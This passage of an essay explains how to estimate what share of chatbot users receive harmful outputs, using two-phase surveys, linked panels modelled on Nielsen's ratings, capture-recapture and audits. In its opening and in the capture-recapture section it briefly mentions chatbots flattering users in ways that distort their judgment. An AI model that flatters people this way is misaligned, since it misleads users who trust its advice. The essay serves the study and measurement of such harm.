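Users may notice flattery and like it, just as they tended to approve of the Claude conversations with more potential to distort their judgment. Someone who thinks a chatbot gave them good advice about their marriage has no reason to report a bad experience. For harms like these, a low survey figure is weak evidence of safety, and a sample of logs reviewed by experts is the better source.

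Other harms appear in surveys but leave little trace in the logs. In BEEF, 27.4% of girls aged 13 to 15 said other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves in the past week, compared with 14.6% of boys. The posts may have been ordinary holiday photos, which a count of rule violations would not include. Instagram can log what a girl looked at and for how long, but it needs a survey to find out how she felt.

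Later consequences are also hard to see in the logs. BEEF asked people whether an experience had stopped or discouraged them from posting. Even for contact from a fake account, which had the smallest effect, 22.6% answered "yes" or "somewhat". Instagram's records would show that these people posted less, but they would show the same drop for someone who had a busy week at school. A chatbot's records contain even less about later events, such as regret over its advice, unless the user comes back and mentions them.

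Phang and colleagues note that harm from repeated use may not occur within any single conversation, so the trial with MIT used questionnaires to measure loneliness, social contact, dependence and problematic use. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end and socialized less. A classifier that judged each conversation separately could have found nothing wrong in any of them.

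People can report that they are lonely, but they can't reliably say whether a chatbot caused it. The trial randomly assigned participants to different versions of ChatGPT and different daily tasks, but participants chose how much to use it beyond the five minutes. Those who socialized less at the start also tended to use it more, so some of the link between heavy use and isolation may exist because isolated people use it more. On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month, though they also socialized less. Since every participant had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either change would have happened without one.

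## Combining survey and logs into one estimate, and having it audited

In *two-phase estimation*, researchers ask a large sample of users one question, then check the conversations of a smaller number of them, including some who said no. The question costs little to ask, but many of the answers are wrong, so researchers use the smaller group for conversation checks, which are more accurate but much more expensive.

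*Choosing good subsamples for regression modelling* (2022) traces the method back at least to 1938. Psychiatric researchers often use it because a clinical interview takes far longer than a questionnaire. In a 1998 German health survey, described in *Psychiatric disorders and urbanization in Germany*, participants answered 12 screening questions. Researchers then invited everyone who screened positive, and a random half of those who screened negative, to a full interview.

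### A worked example

Suppose 20,000 chatbot users answer a question about whether a chatbot sent them unsolicited sexual content in the past four weeks, and 4% say yes. Reviewers then check the conversations of a random 400 of the 800 who said yes and a random 2,000 of the 19,200 who said no.

| Survey answer | Share of respondents | Users reviewed | Exposure found | Estimated exposed users among all 20,000 |
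|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4% | 400 | 100 (25%) | 200 |
| No | 96% | 2,000 | 6 (0.3%) | 58 |

The estimate weights each group by its share of the survey:

reach = 0.04 × 0.25 + 0.96 × 0.003 = 1.3%

The 95% interval is about plus or minus 0.3 percentage points. The survey alone would have given 4%, about three times too high. The review also gives the two error rates that a survey can't measure by itself. About 78% of exposed users (200 of 258) had reported their exposure, and about 3% of unexposed users had wrongly said yes.

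Without the weights, both estimates would be much too high, because the reviewers checked half of the people who said yes but only about a tenth of those who said no. They found 106 exposed users among the 2,400 they checked, or 4.4%, and 100 of those 106 had said yes, which would suggest that the survey caught 94% of cases. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, describe the same mistake in medicine, where researchers often check every patient that an algorithm flags and few or none of the others.

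As with unflagged conversations in the logs, most of the statistical uncertainty (about 60% here) comes from the few cases in the "no" group. With so few cases, the share of exposed users who reported the exposure could be from about 60% to 90%.

To reduce this uncertainty, Tang and colleagues propose running a pilot review to see whether missed cases cluster in groups identifiable from the data, then reviewing those groups more heavily. In their simulations, this made estimates more precise when missed cases were concentrated, but helped little when the available data predicted them poorly. In a chatbot study, the groups might be defined by how many conversations people have or whether they use a chatbot for role-play.

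*Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) warns that efficiency alone doesn't necessarily justify a two-phase study. In the example, researchers could skip the survey and review a simple random sample of users, but they would need to review about 5,700 people instead of 2,400 for the same precision. The survey therefore saves money if reviewing one person costs more than about six times as much as asking one question, which it almost certainly does when each person has dozens of conversations to review.

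### What would bias the result

Refusal of consent is probably the largest problem. In the German survey, 87.6% of the people selected gave interviews. A chatbot study is unlikely to match that, because donation studies have had completion rates of 21% to 27%. If exposed users were half as likely to share their conversations as unexposed users who gave the same survey answer, the true reach would be 2.2%, far above the interval of 1.0% to 1.6%.

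The bias could also go the other way. Someone who said yes as a joke may refuse because they have nothing to show a reviewer. If, among people who said yes, exposed users were twice as likely as the others to consent, and everyone who said no was equally likely to consent, the true figure would be about 0.9%. Researchers could offer people who refuse a less intrusive option, such as running a classifier on their own device and sending back only the result. They should at least publish the estimate under several assumptions about those who refused.

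The review must also cover the same period as the question. If respondents answer about four weeks but reviewers search a year of chat history, the reviewers will find exposures among people who correctly answered no. Both the estimated reach and the apparent forgetting would be too high.

Wrongly labelling one in 1,000 unexposed users in the "no" group as exposed would produce two of that group's six cases. Removing those two cases lowers reach only from 1.3% to 1.2%, but it raises the share of exposed users who reported exposure from 78% to 84%.

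Reviewers also can't read every conversation. If each of the 2,400 users had 80 conversations in four weeks, there would be 192,000, which would take 16,000 hours to read at five minutes each. A classifier would have to sort them first, and reviewers would need to read a sample of the ones it didn't flag, as with operator logs.

### How Nielsen joins device records to a panel

Television ratings firms now combine a small, carefully measured panel with records from millions of devices. Nielsen's system for the United States, Big Data + Panel, uses data from set-top boxes, smart televisions and streaming services. The device records make the sample much larger, which matters most for small audiences. Nielsen's panel sometimes recorded no viewers for a national programme, but this became much less common after Nielsen added the device data, according to AdExchanger's *Nielsen Will Finally Add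 Big Data to Its National TV Currency*.

Device records have two serious faults, according to Nielsen slides published as AAPOR's *Using Designed Data to Correct for Errors in Big Data* (2021). First, they don't cover everyone equally. Set-top box data underrepresented Hispanic people by 33%, Black people by 34% and adults aged 18 to 34 by 17%. Second, they don't show who is watching. Nielsen could buy household information from other companies, but when it compared that information with what it knew about its own panel members, age, race and ethnicity were wrong 20% to 50% of the time.

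The panel, which had about 45,000 households in 2021, helps correct both faults. Some panel households, which Nielsen calls "common homes", also appear in the device records. Nielsen compares the two records of the same television minute by minute to find missing viewing, wrong stations and wrong times, then develops corrections for the rest of the device data. Weighting keeps each source from representing more than its share of the population.

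Nielsen uses statistical models to work out who was watching. It matches anonymous device records to panel members with similar viewing, location, household and time of day, according to a Nielsen text reposted in HispanicAd's *Need to Know*.

These models can go wrong on a large scale. In the first half of 2025, the measured audience aged 25 to 54 was more than 10% smaller on average than a year earlier. The Media Rating Council, the industry's auditing body, considered this and other changes unusual (*MRC Releases Update on the MRC-Accredited Nielsen National Big Data + Panel*, 2026). In September 2025, it told Nielsen to make four improvements to keep its accreditation, including assigning ages and other characteristics to households more accurately and recruiting more people from underrepresented groups.

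Nielsen postponed some of the changes to 31 August 2026 because customers wanted more time to study the effects, according to *MRC Releases Nielsen National Big Data + Panel May 2026 Status Update* (Media Rating Council, 2026). One of the postponed changes was meant to stop the household model from skewing towards older residents, according to *Nielsen sets August 31 for seven changes to US TV ratings currency* (Rijo, 2026). Nielsen also began to make more use of wrist-worn meters, which *Nielsen Changes How It Captures Co-Viewing and Demographic Details* (Seitz, 2026) describes as similar to smart watches. The meters pick up the sound of a programme, so panel members don't have to log in.

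### What an AI version would need

Like set-top box data, an AI company's logs are enormous, cover one service, and don't reliably show who is using it. To correct the logs, researchers would need a panel whose members agree to have their records matched with the company's. These members would serve the same purpose as Nielsen's common homes. Researchers would know their ages, their other accounts and the other chatbots they use, and reviewers would have checked their conversations.

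For example, suppose a company's classifier flags 1% of all its users in a month. In a linked panel of 10,000 users, it flags 100. Reviewers confirm exposure for 60 of these and find another 20 exposed users the classifier missed. The corrected estimate for the whole service is 0.8%.

Adding the logs of millions of other users reduces this figure's margin of error only from about 0.17 percentage points, with the panel alone, to about 0.13. The improvement is limited because the number of users the classifier misses can be estimated only from the panel, even though the logs give a precise count of those it flags. The logs would help more with estimates for single weeks, countries or kinds of harm, where the panel would have only a few cases. Those estimates would assume that the classifier makes the same errors in every group, an assumption that failed for Magidson's correction in Philadelphia.

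Estimates for minors would also depend on how well the company can guess ages. Suppose a service has 100,000 users under 18 and 900,000 adults, and its age model identifies 80% of the minors but wrongly marks 5% of the adults as minors. More than a third of the users marked as minors would then be adults. If the true reach is 2% for minors and 0.5% for adults, the company would report about 1.5% for minors. A linked panel with known ages could reveal the error.

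An organisation other than the AI company should recruit the panel and do the matching. If the company knew which accounts belonged to panel members, it could give them safer replies than everyone else, or at least people would suspect that it did. Researchers would also have to update the corrections whenever the company released a new model, since both the harmful replies and the classifier's mistakes could change. Refusal of consent could bias this panel, as it could the two-phase survey.

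### Why the overlap between two lists is misleading

*Capture-recapture* estimates a total number of people by comparing two incomplete lists, so it may seem to make the review unnecessary. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose 450 users truthfully report a harmful reply, a classifier finds 500 exposed users in the logs, and 330 people are on both lists. The classifier found 330 of the 450 users who reported one, or 73%. If it also found 73% of all exposed users, the total number exposed is 500 / 0.73, or about 680.

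This works only if being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. That is unlikely here, because both users and the classifier detect blatant replies more easily. The table shows a case where the true number is 1,000.

| Kind of reply | Users exposed | Reported by the user | Found by the classifier | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 500 | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| Subtle | 500 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
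| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 500 | 330 |

The two lists together contain 620 different people. A capture-recapture estimate would be that about 60 more people are missing from both lists, but the actual number is 380, and nearly all of them received subtle replies.

The estimate can also be too high. If users mostly report replies that the classifier labels harmless, while the classifier mostly flags flattery that users enjoy, the two lists will have little overlap and the formula will overestimate how many people both lists missed. False reports can also raise the estimate. If the survey list included another 600 people who had received no harmful reply, and none of them were on the classifier's list, the estimate would rise from about 680 to about 1,590.

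*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem in disease records. The doctors who record a disease in hospital data are often the ones who report it to other registers, so cases missing from one source tend to be missing from the other. The paper recommends using at least three sources, because two aren't enough to test whether they are independent. For chatbots, the obvious third source is complaints, but people mainly complain about blatantly harmful replies, so complaints would probably miss the same cases as the survey and logs.

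Giving a range is more honest. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) develops intervals that require only an assumed limit on how strongly the lists are related. In the example, the odds that the classifier finds a user are about six times as high for users who reported the reply as for those who didn't. A researcher who allowed for anything from no relationship to a factor of ten would get a range of about 680 to 1,240, before accounting for sampling error. That range includes the true number but is too wide to be very useful.

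The best solution is to make one of the lists a random sample. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports had identified 64 patients with confirmed recurrences. The researchers also had the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients checked. Of these, 188 weren't among the 64, and 19 of those 188 (10.1%) had a recurrence. Applying this share to all 965 patients not among the 64 gives about 97.5 more recurrences, for a total of 161.5.

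The hospital reports therefore included only about 40% of the recurrences. The 95% interval for the total was 130 to 204. The usual capture-recapture formula gave a similar total, 159, but with a wider interval of 120 to 263.

An AI company could do the same with the cases it already knows about from complaints, classifiers and press reports. It would confirm those cases, check a random sample of its other users, and add the two results. Even very unrepresentative known cases would not bias the total, because the random sample covers everyone else. As in the two-phase survey, the estimate would still depend on people agreeing to the check and reviewers recognizing a harmful reply.

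### What Ernst & Young checked at Meta

Readers outside the company can't repeat these calculations without its data, so they have to trust the company or an auditor. In May 2022, Meta published an opinion by the accounting firm EY on its enforcement figures for October to December 2021, including the share of views that went to content that broke its rules.

EY tested whether Meta had effective internal controls over the figures and had calculated them accurately under Meta's criteria. It concluded that Meta's statements on both points were fair "in all material respects". The audit makes invented numbers and spreadsheet errors less likely.

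EY gave no assurance about Meta's policies or about how Meta identified and labelled posts that broke them. It also cautioned that different acceptable methods of measurement could produce materially different results. In an appendix that EY didn't examine, Meta explains that at least two people label every sampled post and a third decides when they disagree. Meta also acknowledges that labelling mistakes could affect the result, and that the sample covers only the parts of its services that account for more than 90% of views.

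An AI company could pass a similar examination with a classifier that missed half of all harmful replies, as long as it added up the results correctly. A useful audit would also have to test the labels. The auditor should draw its own random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations and have independent experts label them without seeing the company's labels. It should also check which conversations the company excluded before sampling.

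### The Media Rating Council and the 2005 debate

American broadcasters have had a system for such audits since the 1960s. After congressional hearings on the accuracy of ratings, a House committee decided that the industry should regulate itself. Broadcasters then set up what is now the Media Rating Council (MRC). Its members are broadcasters, advertisers, agencies and others who use ratings. Companies that produce ratings can't join, but they pay the direct cost of their audits.

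George Ivie, the MRC's director, described the audit process to senators at a 2005 hearing, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 1372, the FAIR Ratings Act* (2011). Each year EY, which also did these audits, examined everything from recruitment to the final calculations and wrote a report of 150 to 300 pages. MRC members reviewed the report and voted on accreditation.

The hearing took place because Nielsen had been introducing people meters in large cities without waiting for the MRC's approval. In New York, the auditors found that Nielsen had misclassified some panel members by race and origin, and that too many households had faulty data. The MRC withheld accreditation on 27 May 2004, but Nielsen began selling the ratings a week later. It received conditional accreditation in October, after reducing the faults and submitting a plan to correct the classifications.

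Senator Conrad Burns, who had once run a network of radio and television stations, proposed a law to make Nielsen submit to MRC audits and accept changes if its ratings fell below minimum standards. He argued that Nielsen needed effective oversight because its customers had no alternative. He also wondered what would happen to voluntary cooperation once Congress stopped paying attention.

The MRC was wary of the power the bill offered it. Ivie said it had not sought legislation and that the bill raised difficult questions about competition law and the MRC's own liability. It wanted audits and data on the effects of new products before they went on sale, but not a blanket ban on unaccredited products. It preferred a voluntary code of conduct. The bill did not become law.

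Losing accreditation can still hurt a ratings company. Nielsen lost it for national television in September 2021 and regained it in 2023. Marketing Dive reports that several rival firms became stronger competitors during that time. In October 2026, the MRC revoked or denied accreditation for Nielsen's portable meters in nearly two dozen markets, according to MediaPost's *MRC Revokes, Denies Nearly Two Dozen Nielsen PPM Markets* (2026).

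This pressure works in television because advertisers and broadcasters trade on the ratings and can demand better ones. AI companies don't sell harm statistics, so a purely voluntary system seems less likely to work for AI, though schools, insurers and large business customers might eventually ask for audited figures. Burns's argument about monopoly is also stronger for AI, because a rival can set up another television panel but can't obtain another company's conversations.

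The MRC is a poor model for public disclosure because its audit reports are still confidential, according to the *MRC-accreditaties* page of CIM, the Belgian audience research body. But ratings companies must tell their customers about their sampling frame, response rates, data adjustments and errors in earlier publications. An AI company could publish all of this without revealing any conversations.

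### What AI companies disclose now

In *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use*, Balayn, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2026) examined 111 public documents from the major developers, including technical reports, marketing material and notes for programmers. The study, led from Microsoft Research, found a wide range of information about how people use AI, but the documents described potential uses more often than actual ones and rarely specified where or when people used the systems. Many gave too little detail about their methods or made claims broader than their data could support.

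The study was about use in general, not harm, but the same gaps would make a harm estimate almost impossible to interpret. Balayn and colleagues suggest checking whether a document describes the systems, users and interactions it studied, and whether these support its conclusions. OpenAI's 2025 mental health figures would do only moderately well on that test, because OpenAI reported the period and the population but not the classifiers' error rates.

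Laws in the European Union and the United States require several related disclosures:

- **The EU's Digital Services Act** requires online platforms to publish reports on content moderation, including indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. It also gives approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Whether a chatbot is covered depends on how the law classifies the service.
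- **The EU's AI Act** requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.
- **California's SB 53**, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It is mainly concerned with catastrophic risks.
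- **California's SB 243**, also signed in 2025, covers companion chatbots. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service.

None of these laws requires a company to estimate what share of its users receive a harmful output. Incident reports cover only the cases a company learns about, so they have the same weakness as complaints. California's count of crisis referrals is closer to a usage statistic, but it counts the times the chatbot did something right. A company whose chatbot failed to recognize suicidal users would report fewer referrals and might look safer.

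Balayn and colleagues mention a proposed federal law, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure standards. A short requirement to measure reach by a stated method and let an outside auditor repeat the labelling would improve estimates of how many users encounter harmful outputs more than another general duty to report on risks would.

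### What a published estimate should state

A reader should be able to recalculate the estimate and see which assumptions it depends on. That requires:

- the written definition of the harmful output, with examples of borderline cases, and who applied it
- whether the figure is a share of messages, conversations, accounts or people
- the period, the country, the age group and the versions of the model in use
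- how the researchers drew the sample, and how many people refused or dropped out at each step, including consent to a review
- which conversations they could not examine, such as deleted chats, business accounts and other companies' chatbots, and roughly what share of the total these make up
- the exact survey question or classifier threshold, with its sensitivity and false-positive rate
- how many flagged and unflagged cases people reviewed, and how many they found harmful in each group
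- the estimate before and after correction, with an interval that covers labelling error as well as sampling error
- how the estimate changes if those who refused were exposed more or less often than those who took part
- any change in method since the last estimate, with at least one period measured both ways
- who audited the figure, who paid them, and whether they checked the labels or only the arithmetic
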